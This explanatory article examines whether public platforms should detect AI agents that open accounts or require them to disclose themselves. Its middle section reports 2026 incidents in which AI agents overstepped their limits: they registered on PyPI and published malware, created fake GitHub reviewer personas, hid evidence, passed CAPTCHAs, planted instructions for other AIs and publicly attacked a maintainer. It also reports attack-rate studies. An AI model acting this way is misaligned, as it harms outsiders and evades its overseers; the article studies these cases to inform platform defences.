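# Should public platforms detect AI agents that open accounts, or require them to disclose themselves?

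## Accounts, AI agents and what a platform can ask at sign-up

An account on a public platform lets whoever holds the login post, upload or comment under one name, and the platform can restrict or close it if the holder breaks the rules. Platforms designed their sign-up pages for people and treated automated registration as a spammer's tactic. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions online over many steps, such as filling in forms, sending messages and publishing code. By 2026 agents could open accounts on code hosts, software registries and other services, usually because a customer wanted an account, though in at least one security test nobody had asked for one. Platforms can therefore no longer safely assume that whoever signs up is either a person or a spammer. A platform can respond by trying to detect agents that hide, requiring agents to disclose themselves,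 or asking for something that has little to do with AI, such as evidence that a person will answer for the account.

Researchers have not settled on a definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent products, each of which had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into its own steps, change things outside the conversation and handle loosely specified tasks. The ability to change things matters most at sign-up. A program that fills in a site's registration form, opens the confirmation email and follows the link may well be an agent in this sense, while a chatbot that explains how to register is not. Ordinary bots have completed the same steps for decades by following a fixed script, but an agent can look for another route when a step fails.

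An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and on whose behalf it acts. Its model provider is the company that makes the AI model it runs on, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If a developer runs a coding agent on Anthropic's model Claude, the developer is the operator and Anthropic is the model provider.

### What a sign-up establishes

PyPI, the Python Package Index, is a convenient example because its sign-up procedure is public. Programmers install most software written in Python from it. PyPI's *Terms of Service* (2025) require a username and a valid email address. A real name is optional, and a free account needs no payment details. GitHub is the best-known site for storing and sharing program code, and its *Terms of Service* also require an email address and leave the real name optional.

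Many services add a test for automated clients at this point. It may be a visible puzzle, usually called a CAPTCHA, or a script that scores the visitor's browser and network connection in the background. Some services then send a code to a phone number or ask for a payment card. The service creates the account once the visitor accepts the terms.

According to PyPI's *Common questions*, before publishing a first release a new account holder must still verify their email address, set up a second login factor and create an upload token, a secret string that a program uses in place of a password. PyPI has required the second factor from every user since January 2024, as Fiedler (2024) announced in *2FA Required for PyPI*.

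Each step proves something narrow. A verified address shows that the user controls a mailbox. PyPI requires one so that its administrators can reach the people who maintain projects, and because verification makes it harder to open accounts in bulk. The second factor is often a short-lived code from an authentication app. PyPI displays a secret key as a QR code and as text, and any program that holds the key can compute the codes. This protects an honest user whose password has leaked, but it isn't evidence that a human set up the account. Uploading a release isn't evidence of a human either, because PyPI has dropped its browser form for releases and recommends a command-line tool, so human developers also publish by running a program.

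How much these sign-up steps slow an agent depends on its persistence. In *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque call the usual sequence of browser login, dashboard, copied token and second-factor prompt "a wall built for humans" and say it completely stops an agent working in the background. They were introducing a product that removes these steps. A Claude model registered on PyPI without such help during a 2026 test. Anthropic says the model got its mailbox from a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

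Platforms rely on their terms of service to make a person responsible for each account. Both PyPI and GitHub require a human to create the account and forbid registration by bots. GitHub allows machine accounts, used only for automated tasks, if a reachable individual accepts the terms and takes responsibility for the account. But a platform can't tell from the click that accepts the terms whether a person or an AI agent made it.

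### Three ways an agent comes to use an account

In the simplest arrangement, an operator lets an agent use the operator's existing account, for example to read messages, fill in forms or draft replies. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on who may authorise such access, calls the agent an account-level proxy, which acts for the account holder within the holder's permission and acquires no right of its own to enter the platform. Checks at registration are useless here because the account holder passed them before the agent began using the account.

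In other cases the operator sends the agent to open an account. Cloudflare, which hosts websites and applications, built a procedure for this with the payments firm Stripe (Cloudflare, 2026). The operator signs in to Stripe and tells the agent what to build, and the agent picks a service from a catalogue. Stripe then attests to the operator's identity, and Cloudflare creates an account and returns credentials that the agent can use. If the operator's email address already belongs to a Cloudflare customer, the operator instead sees an ordinary permission screen. Stripe supplies a payment token so that the agent never handles the card number. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider. A human must still accept Cloudflare's terms.

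Less than two months later, Cloudflare began letting agents without credentials put applications online before any user has signed up. The applications run in temporary preview accounts, and an accountable customer may sign up afterwards (Cloudflare, *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments*, 2026).

An agent can also open an account on its own initiative, when it works out that one would help with the task its operator set. In Anthropic's test, the model registered on PyPI during a hacking exercise, although nobody had told it to join a public registry. The operator in such a case may well bear responsibility, but no person chose the platform or agreed to its terms.

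A platform may not be able to tell from the sign-up form whether the operator asked for an account or the agent decided to open one itself. The distinction can be unclear to the operator too, since telling an agent to "get this published" may or may not be a request to open an account. A rule that depends on the operator's intention therefore needs evidence from outside the form, such as the attestation that Stripe provides.

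### Four questions that platforms run together

A platform that worries about agents at sign-up could be asking any of these:

1. Is software acting?
2. Which agent is it, and for whom does it act?
3. Does a distinct person stand behind the account?
4. Who is that person?

Detection means inferring from technical signals or behaviour that an undisclosed agent is using an account. It can show only whether software is acting, so even a perfect detector would not distinguish a hobbyist's publishing assistant from a fraudster's bot. Disclosure is a statement that an AI agent runs the account. If the statement is true, it also establishes that software is acting, and it may include the names of the agent and its operator.

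*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which separates one agent from another as a lasting unit with coherent goals. Thick identity is hard to establish. An agent can copy itself seventeen times for one errand, consult models from other companies and then disappear, and it is unclear whether that makes one agent or eighteen. Arbel and colleagues need an answer because they want law to act on agents directly. A platform that registers accounts can often rely on thin identity, because if it knows which operator to contact, it can leave open how many agents were at work.

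An older worry is whether a different person is behind each account. In a Sybil attack, someone runs many accounts that look like different people, to gain influence or escape limits. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* gave the problem its standard treatment, for networks of computers that know each other only through messages. Suppose such a system admits a newcomer only after a test of resources, such as a computation that the weakest honest participant can just manage. An attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants, but this limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. If newcomers take it one after another, the attacker can reuse the same computing power for each test and create an unlimited number of false identities.

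People join public platforms at different times, so the same person or program can solve one sign-up puzzle after another and open many accounts. A puzzle adds work to each account without limiting the number, and software that solves puzzles easily reduces that work. Douceur concluded that a system of strangers needs a trusted authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different entity, and that many systems rely on one implicitly. For example, a platform that allows one account per phone number relies on phone companies.

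Agents cannot themselves prove that they are distinct from one another. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which deals with agents on blockchains, considers proof of personhood, which is evidence that a distinct living person stands behind an account. This evidence need not reveal who the person is. Such schemes tie each identity to a body or to a network of acquaintances. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) objects that an agent has no body and that an operator can duplicate an agent for almost nothing. A platform can still ask for proof of the person behind an agent, but that proof doesn't show whether the person or the agent is typing.

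Banks carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify a customer's legal identity, usually from an official document. Arbel and colleagues compare thin identity to KYC rules. The comparison is apt in that both exist to find someone accountable, but a platform can have an accountable contact without holding a copy of anyone's passport.

Software can open an account for one real person whose name the platform doesn't know. For example, a developer asks a coding agent to publish a library that reads dates. She has no account on the registry, so the agent opens one with her email address and uploads the code. The registry has no way to know that software is acting for her unless the agent declares it. It also doesn't know her name, because it holds only a username and an email address.

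Now suppose she tells the agent to open forty accounts so that thirty-nine of them can praise the library. The software and its operator are the same as before, so only a check on the person would show that anything was wrong. If she does the same job by hand over a weekend, using forty mailboxes, a detector for agents will correctly find nothing, because no agent is involved.

### Why one account can reach many machines

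A code host such as GitHub stores the files of software projects in repositories. When a repository is public, any user can make a copy, called a fork, and change it. The user can then send the original project a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes. A maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, accepts or rejects it. So a person normally has to approve a stranger's code before it reaches the project's users.

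A package registry works without that person. It is a public store, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, from which computers install software automatically. On PyPI, a project's owners publish releases under its name, and anyone can download the files. When a developer types the name, an installer fetches the files and any other packages they need. Company servers do the same many times a day with nobody watching. No one at PyPI has to approve a release before it goes up. The package from Anthropic's test came from a new account with no reputation, but it stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

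Registries therefore worry most about malicious code. Answering the four questions doesn't show whether a package is safe, because a fully identified person can publish malware and plenty of good software comes from people who use pseudonyms.

Floods of new accounts and projects are a more mundane problem, and a more frequent one. Spammers regularly return to PyPI because search engines rank its pages well and a project description can contain a scam. When administrators can't keep up, or see some other threat, they may suspend all new registrations or new projects, which also makes honest newcomers wait. Volunteers do most of the maintenance, and an agent can use up their limited attention even if it isn't malicious.

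Fake consensus is a greater threat to code hosts. A maintainer who hesitates over a pull request may give way if several other users seem to want it. Those users may be fake personas, which are accounts made to look as if they belong to separate, real people. People can do this without AI, but agents make it easier to maintain many personas at once, each with a plausible manner and history. The AI Incident Database lists attempts by agents to manipulate real developers into accepting malicious code during a British government test in July 2026.

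These problems are worse when nobody can trace the damage. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) observes that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, but that the evidence needed to trace them is split between two parties. The platform sees the account, the network traffic and the harm, while the model provider sees its model's input and output text and knows which customer paid for it. Neither can match its records to the other's without help. When agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack before anyone connected it with OpenAI. Investigators can piece such a case together by hand, but Chocron and colleagues doubt that they can do so as fast as agents produce incidents. If an operator runs a model on private hardware, no provider has records to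 match.

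## What AI agents did when they opened accounts in 2026

Two security tests that went wrong in 2026 show in detail how AI agents behave when a platform asks them to register. The main agent in both ran on Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. Both tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of secret data, the flag. Nobody asked the model to open an account on a public platform. A third case, from February 2026, happened outside testing and began when an agent's contribution to a popular Python library was rejected.

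### A malicious package on PyPI

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, gives the fullest description of the first incident and corrects a shorter one from July. Mythos 5 was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. During the exercise, the model found a document instructing a fictional company's new developers to install a Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI. The model decided to publish one containing malicious code and wait for the company's simulated computers to install it. It then set out to join the real PyPI registry.

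To publish the package, the model needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. Getting an email address required a phone number, which cost money. The model tried several ways of getting money, but all of them failed, so it never obtained a number. Eventually it went back to looking for an email address, found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, and used it to register.

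Anthropic numbered the model's actions up to 1,881, which gives an idea of how long all this took. The model settled on its plan by action 69 and began trying email providers at about action 85. From about action 300 to action 560 it looked for a phone number and, briefly, for money. It did not upload the package until around action 1,400. In July Anthropic said that a human participant would probably have realised, after going to such lengths, that the registry was real. A human might also have got bored, whereas the agent lost little by the delay except computing time.

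PyPI's registration page had bot protection, which didn't stop the model from registering but was a strong hint that it was on the real internet. At action 81, the model wrote in its reasoning that this "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it noted that uploading malware to the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and not acceptable, but then concluded that it was fairly certain the internet it was using was simulated.

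The model went on to publish three versions of the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the one serious breach, one of these systems leaked its login credentials to the model, which used them to enter a security company's live database. In July Anthropic identified that system as a security scanner and did not say what the other 14 were. By September it believed that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. If so, no ordinary developer ran the code.

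PyPI removed the package within an hour. According to Anthropic, PyPI's security systems did this automatically. Anthropic discovered the incident only later, when it reviewed 141,006 old test runs, and then informed the PyPI team. The package was therefore removed because it was malware, before anyone had identified its publisher as an AI agent. The model continued after the removal and was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

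### Fake reviewers on GitHub

The second incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and this time they deliberately gave the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in a single run.

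Most of the 19 belonged to a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent between July 25 and July 28. The agent had chosen an open-source project on GitHub whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's follow-up study (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined how the model justified this choice. The project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and the model often inferred from it that the maintainer was an AI agent planted as a target. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a human who uses coding assistants would have such a file too.

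The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and submitted a pull request that contained malicious code. One of the fake identities pretended to have reviewed the code, according to Simon Willison, a software developer who wrote about AISI's technical report. After a GitHub user publicly identified the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence, claimed that the malicious code had been included by accident and arranged more fake endorsements. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the agent timed these endorsements to look like independent feedback. The agent also considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

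Besides attacking through the pull request, the agent sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. It also planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to read and follow.

One agent posted public messages on GitHub inviting other agents on the same exercise to collaborate, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had left behind. AISI found that later agents discovered and used these accounts. A check at registration could have stopped only the agent that opened the accounts, because the others didn't register. The sharing also means that the 10 runs weren't independent, which is a reason not to calculate a rate from them.

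AISI noticed the activity on the morning of July 28, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI then notified GitHub, which confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms of service. According to the law firm Lowenstein, GitHub and AISI worked together to suspend the account, remove what the agent had left and notify the users it had contacted. AISI mentions no earlier alert from GitHub, so GitHub may well have seen nothing unusual about the accounts for three days.

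GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the incident bears more directly on sign-up checks, though it got less attention. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model registered accounts at six companies whose services give a machine a public name or address on the internet, and got past four CAPTCHAs. Its attack then failed because of a technical mistake unrelated to the accounts.

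### A rejected contribution to matplotlib

Scott Shambaugh described the third case in a February 2026 blog post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, the Python library that many scientists use to draw charts. An agent that used GitHub under the name MJ Rathbun sent matplotlib a pull request meant to make some code faster. Shambaugh closed it because the project wanted a human to answer for each contribution and had set this task aside for human newcomers. The agent then looked into Shambaugh's background and published an article accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping, apparently to shame him into accepting the code.

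Nobody managed to trace the operator. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so no central company could look up who had started it. Shambaugh publicly asked the operator to get in touch. Someone eventually did so anonymously, described the agent as a kind of social experiment and denied having ordered the attack. Outsiders can't check that denial without knowing who the operator is, and it remains uncertain how much of the episode was the agent's own doing.

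The code wasn't malware, and the damage was limited to one person's reputation, but no laboratory was watching this agent. AISI could stop its agents within an hour because they ran on its machines, while Shambaugh had only this agent's GitHub account name and website.

### How far the tests carry over to ordinary use

Both tests ran under conditions that made misbehavior more likely. The testers had switched off cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking by released models. AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs an error in the prompt made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. But in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still misbehaved.

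Anthropic found that one of its normal safeguards, the classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the PyPI attack. Such classifiers help platforms only against agents whose providers use them. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the incident, because the model's arguments that everything was simulated misled them too.

Outside researchers disagree about how seriously to take AISI's incident. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute as saying, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who deliberately equip capable agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming in AI systems, wants people to take the incident extremely seriously. Similar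 behaviour has appeared in models from several developers, all of which have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

A platform doesn't have to settle this argument, because Mitchell's malicious operator and Hobbhahn's disobedient agent would fill in the same sign-up form. The tests are good evidence of what a capable agent can get through once it tries, but much weaker evidence of how often agents will try. After the July disclosure, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only four incidents of this severity. Most of the transcripts it searched showed no sign of internet access, so the search doesn't give a usable rate either.

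Anthropic built a simulated exercise that resembled the PyPI case and had no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% means for the real internet.

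Järviniemi and colleagues tested more models on a wider range of situations. They wrote 100 simulated scenarios, each with a hacking task, a permitted target and notes on earlier failed attempts. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined the reasons models gave for not doing so.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
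|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5 scored about 30% in Anthropic's replication and 1% here. The two tests use different scenarios and definitions of harm, so neither figure can be treated as the model's general rate. The drop from Mythos 5 to its successors is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), while the newer Anthropic models suspected this much more often. They may have behaved better because they were better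 aligned, or because they thought they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra's 32%, by contrast, may overstate its rate on the real internet, because it stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

The third column is the relevant one for platforms. It shows that when Mythos 5 did not attack, it had mostly met an obstacle or expected to. In one scenario, it noted that it could not get an email account or pass GitHub's CAPTCHA. A simulator produced those refusals, so they are not evidence about GitHub's real CAPTCHA, but they do suggest that obstacles stopped the model in cases where ethical objections did not. Järviniemi and colleagues expect such models to attack more often where attacking is easier.

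### Whether it helps to tell the agent

In September Anthropic dropped the explanation it had leaned towards in July, that the agent in each test had honestly mistaken a real platform for a simulated one. A platform could perhaps correct such a mistake with a plain notice. Anthropic changed its view partly because of an experiment in which it took the evidence that Mythos 5 had met during the PyPI run and showed it piece by piece to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

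In AISI's follow-up on the GitHub case, Järviniemi and colleagues stopped the model just before it submitted the malicious code and edited its progress notes. They inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. Then they let it continue with simulated tools. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its attack rate did not fall, and with all 16 edits it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

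Anthropic got a better result when it inserted a blunter message into the output of one of the model's tools, stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of attempts it looked for a simulated registry to use instead. Reminding the model which systems were in scope also worked, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped at once in 90% of attempts when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when it had read the reminder three steps earlier.

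These results may give platforms a reason to post a clear notice to automated visitors, since a notice takes little effort to add and some agents will heed it. It would work best at the point of upload, because an agent may read a sign-up page hundreds of steps before it does any harm. However, neither experiment tested a notice on a real platform, and a notice would not stop an operator who intends harm.

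### Which barriers held

The table below lists the obstacles the agents met in the three cases. "Held" means the agent did not get past the obstacle, even if it later found a way round it.

| Barrier | Where | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that a human must register | PyPI, GitHub | Did not hold | Agents opened accounts on both |
| Protection against bots at sign-up | PyPI | Did not hold | The model registered |
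| CAPTCHAs | Internet naming and address services | Did not hold | GPT-5.6 Sol got past four |
| Email address | PyPI | Did not hold | The model found a mailbox after a long search |
| Phone number | Email providers | Held | The model never obtained one |
| Payment | Phone number services | Held | The model found no money |
| Second login factor | PyPI | Did not hold | The model published, and PyPI requires the factor from everyone who does |
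| Network restrictions | GitHub | Did not hold | The agent got past some of them |
| Isolation of malware scanners | Security vendors | Failed once | One of 15 systems leaked credentials |
| Automatic malware removal | PyPI | Held late | Removal within an hour, after 15 installations |
| Scrutiny by other users | GitHub | Held | A user publicly identified the malware |
| Review by a maintainer | GitHub project in AISI's test | Held | The maintainer refused the code |
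| Review by a maintainer | matplotlib | Held | Shambaugh closed the pull request, and the agent attacked him in an article |

The phone and payment requirements blocked the model, but other companies set them, and PyPI asks for neither. The model avoided them by finding a mailbox provider that required less, so PyPI's email requirement was only as strict as the least strict provider it accepted. Any platform that relies on another company's checks has the same weakness. These cases don't establish that PyPI should ask for phone numbers, which would also burden honest users. None of them involved an agent whose operator had given it a phone number and a payment card, as many operators will.

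Maintainers turned down both pull requests, but only the one in AISI's test contained malware. That is a single case of review stopping malware, and AISI thought the attempt came close to succeeding, because only people's vigilance prevented it, with no technical barrier behind them. Reviewing was also hard on the maintainers. The one in AISI's test had to resist what looked like several colleagues, and Shambaugh became the subject of a hostile article. PyPI has no such reviewer and did not delay the new account's first package, so automatic scanners had to catch the malware after it was public. If Anthropic is right about the 15 systems, the scanners were quick enough to spare ordinary users.

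The table probably makes sign-up checks look weaker than they are. An agent that gives up at a CAPTCHA leaves no incident to investigate, while one that gets through and causes trouble may end up in a report. Any agent that got through unnoticed would also be missing, which would bias the table in the other direction. These cases show that a determined agent can pass CAPTCHAs and email checks, but they can't be used to calculate how often those checks fail.

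Almost none of the barriers that stopped agents depended on knowing that the account belonged to an AI agent. PyPI's systems looked for malicious code, the maintainer in AISI's case judged a pull request, and the phone number services required payment. The exception was matplotlib, where Shambaugh knew that the project's rule about human contributors applied because the agent's own website described it as an AI agent.

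## Setting the account rule: ban, permit or label

A platform can forbid automated accounts, allow them if a person takes responsibility for each one, or allow them if they carry a label that other users can see. Most large platforms combine these rules. GitHub forbids software from opening an account but lets it use one that a person has opened. The social network X requires both a label and a responsible person.

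An account rule has some uses even if the platform can't tell when someone breaks it. The agents in the 2026 tests opened accounts on GitHub and PyPI despite the rules there, but a ban still gives moderators a reason to close an account without first proving that it did harm. If they happen to learn that software runs an account, perhaps because the agent's own website mentions it, they can act the same day. Volunteer moderators need such a rule more than GitHub does, because they have to justify their decisions to other users, while GitHub's terms already let it close any account "at any time, with or without cause".

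A ban mainly hurts honest operators. Those who obey it don't open accounts for their agents, and those who admit to running an agent lose the account. Operators who don't disclose their agents will often keep their accounts.

If a platform permits automated accounts that have a responsible person, honest operators can join without breaking the rules. The platform also has someone to contact when an agent malfunctions, so it need not start by closing the account. This rule does little about an operator who signs up with a throwaway address. A label mainly helps other users, who can give less weight to an endorsement if they know that software wrote it. But once honest agents carry labels, people may assume that every unlabelled account is human, which will benefit agents that hide.

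### GitHub's machine accounts

GitHub's current terms, in effect since April 27, 2026, require a human to create every account, including machine accounts. The individual who sets up a machine account must accept the terms on its behalf and supply a valid email address. Several people may direct the account, but its owner remains ultimately responsible. One person may hold one free personal account and one free machine account.

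The definition is older than AI agents. GitHub (2020) used almost the same words in its terms for corporate customers, at a time when machine accounts typically ran tests or copied files on a schedule. Those programs did not decide to sign up for accounts, so it hardly mattered whether the rule was about the person who wanted the account or whoever filled in the form. With AI agents, whoever wants the account and whoever fills in the form can be different.

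Suppose a developer tells her agent to open a machine account for its own use, gives her own email address and is willing to take responsibility for the account. If the agent completes the registration, it breaks GitHub's rule that a human must set the account up. If she accepts the terms herself and the agent fills in the rest of the form, the rule's wording leaves it unclear whether she has complied. Neither case seems harmful, and she can avoid the problem by filling in the form herself, which takes two minutes. GitHub presumably cares more about her agreement to the terms than about who does the typing, and a rule could treat the two separately, as Cloudflare's procedure with Stripe already does.

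The case is harder when an agent opens an account without being told to, as the one in the PyPI test did. GitHub's definition of a user includes anyone who "directs the use of the Account in the performance of its functions". That probably covers a developer who asked for an account, even if she never saw the form. It is a poor fit for an operator who doesn't know the account exists. GitHub can still close the account, but no person has agreed to be responsible for it.

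An owner with fifty agents can apparently run them all through one machine account, because GitHub limits the number of free accounts, not the number of agents. If one agent starts sending bad code, GitHub can't suspend it without stopping the other forty-nine, and maintainers may not be able to tell which agent sent what. Separate accounts would solve that problem, but forty-nine of them would exceed the free allowance. The owner could perhaps pay for more, since the limit covers only free accounts. A company might instead ask fifty employees to set up one machine account each, but the terms also limit a legal entity to one free account, and it isn't clear which clause would take precedence. The limit makes more sense as a way to restrain the use of free accounts for fake personas than as a way to manage agents.

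Many agents will work through a developer's personal account instead of having their own. GitHub limits machine accounts to automated tasks, but its account rules don't bar automated tasks from personal accounts. The rules forbid several people from sharing a login, but that doesn't clearly apply to an agent, since an agent isn't a person. Account holders answer for everything that happens under their accounts, so GitHub has someone to hold responsible. Other users may not know that an agent is at work, though, because the terms don't require a label even on a machine account.

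They also do not guarantee that other users can find the owner, who may be known publicly only by a username. Scott Shambaugh had this problem with the operator of MJ Rathbun.

### Wikipedia's approval of bots

English Wikipedia has a much more demanding system. Its bot policy, as worded in May 2024, requires an operator to get approval before a bot performs any action that the site logs, including creating accounts. The operator, who should be an experienced editor in good standing, files a public request stating precisely what the bot will do. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically skilled volunteers, then usually allows a short trial. The operator checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes, other editors comment, and the group approves or declines the task. A completely new task usually needs another request.

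An approved Wikipedia bot edits from a separate account, which normally has "Bot" at the end of its name and a page that identifies the operator. The operator must repair any damage the bot does and answer questions politely and promptly. Any administrator may block an automated account that lacks approval. Wikipedia therefore bans bots by default and requires those it admits to have a label and a responsible person. This system takes a good deal of volunteer time for each bot, which would be hard to find on a site where thousands of people want to use agents.

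The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an article in a newsletter about Wikipedia, describes how this system handled an AI agent in March 2026. The agent, whose account was also called TomWikiAssist, wrote several new articles and edited others on AI safety and forecasting. Its operator had built it with Claude and OpenClaw, the free agent software that MJ Rathbun also used. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the prose as AI-generated and flagged it on March 6. The agent then admitted that it was an AI and posted a notice on its user page taking responsibility for checking the accuracy of its own work, but an editor blocked the agent.

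Wikipedia's existing rules were enough to block the agent. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*, editors blocked it indefinitely for running unapproved bot scripts, and it conceded on its blog that it had not filed for approval. But the rules were of little help in finding someone to hold responsible. An agent's own promise to take responsibility means little, because no one can make it repair anything once its operator switches it off. A few days later, the agent volunteered what it said was its operator's full name. Editors had no easy way to check the name, and Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's real identity. The agent may therefore have broken a privacy rule by supplying the information that the bot policy exists to collect.

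On March 19 editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had not declared itself. The Wikipedian says the account was editing a range of articles through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from home internet connections, and ignored warnings. Editors blocked it, as they had blocked TomWikiAssist. Being honest had not helped TomWikiAssist, although an honest operator could have applied for approval first.

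Wikipedia's editors also tightened the rule on content that month. The old rule only banned using AI to create articles from scratch, while the new one also bans using it to rewrite them, according to Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to 'generate or rewrite' articles* (2026). Editors may still use AI for translation and copy-editing. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* adds that editors may accept an AI model's suggestions for improving their own prose if they review them and the model adds no content of its own. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the change, was thinking partly of agents that can "run wild 24 hours per day".

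A content rule has an advantage over an account rule on Wikipedia, because editors can remove an AI-written article without establishing whether a person or an agent submitted it. It also rules out most of what an agent might want to do there. AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* reports that Jimmy Wales would not let agents edit directly, but thought they could still alert human editors to obscure news.

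Even a strict approval system depends on operators applying, and even an operator as easy to identify as OpenAI may not. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced in October 2026 that OpenAI's agents had edited its sites without the disclosure and approval required of bots. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that some of these edits were potentially malicious attempts to use a citation tool as a relay for fetching data from other websites.

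### Labels on Reddit and X

In March 2026, Reddit, a network of discussion forums, announced an "[App]" label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways. Social Media Today reports that developers can register their apps to receive the label, and that unlabelled bots face restrictions or a ban if Reddit detects them. Reddit had already labelled posts from apps built with its own developer tools. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), the label also appeared on account profiles from March 31, and developers were to keep automation in separate accounts.

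Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said web-browsing agents are one kind of automation that might lead Reddit to ask an account to confirm that a person is behind it. Reddit means these checks to be rare. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* gives unusually fast posting as one possible trigger.

The Next Web (2026) reports that in August Reddit further restricted public access to its API, the interface through which outside programs read and post, and told third-party apps to move to its Developer Platform. This gives Reddit more control over declared bots, but an honest operator may now have to rebuild an agent with Reddit's tools to comply, which is far more work than adding a label.

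Reddit also leaves much of the decision to its forums, called subreddits, whose volunteer moderators write their own rules. An agent with a proper [App] label may therefore be welcome in only some subreddits. *AI Rules?* (2024) examined more than 300,000 subreddits and found that rules about AI-generated content were still uncommon, although their number had more than doubled.

X requires automated accounts to disclose more than GitHub does. The operator must switch on an "Automated" label, say in the profile who runs the bot and link the bot to an account that a human manages. The bot may reply only to people who engaged with it first, once per interaction, and must stop when asked. The operator needs X's approval before launching a bot that replies with AI-written text. The label and profile details would let a user who receives a strange reply see at once that software sent it and whom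 to contact, which GitHub's terms don't provide for.

| Platform | Who answers for the account | What other users can see | Approval in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | The owner, who gives an email address | No label required by the terms | None |
| Wikipedia | The operator, who must repair damage | "Bot" in the name and a link to the operator | For every task, usually after a trial |
| Reddit | The developer who registers the app | "[App]" label | Registration |
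| X | The operator, through a linked account that a human manages | "Automated" label and the operator's name | For AI-generated replies |

### Why rules for scripted bots fit agents badly

A scripted bot repeats a task that its author has defined, usually fast and often many times. Platforms wrote their rules for bots that work this way. Wikipedia's norm, for example, is that a bot should make no more than twenty edits a minute without explicit approval. The AI agent TomWikiAssist edited at the pace of a person. In the discussion that followed, some editors argued that the existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered it, and others replied that an agent can cause trouble without working at high speed or volume. These views are compatible, because the rule applied to the agent even though its speed would not have drawn an editor's attention.

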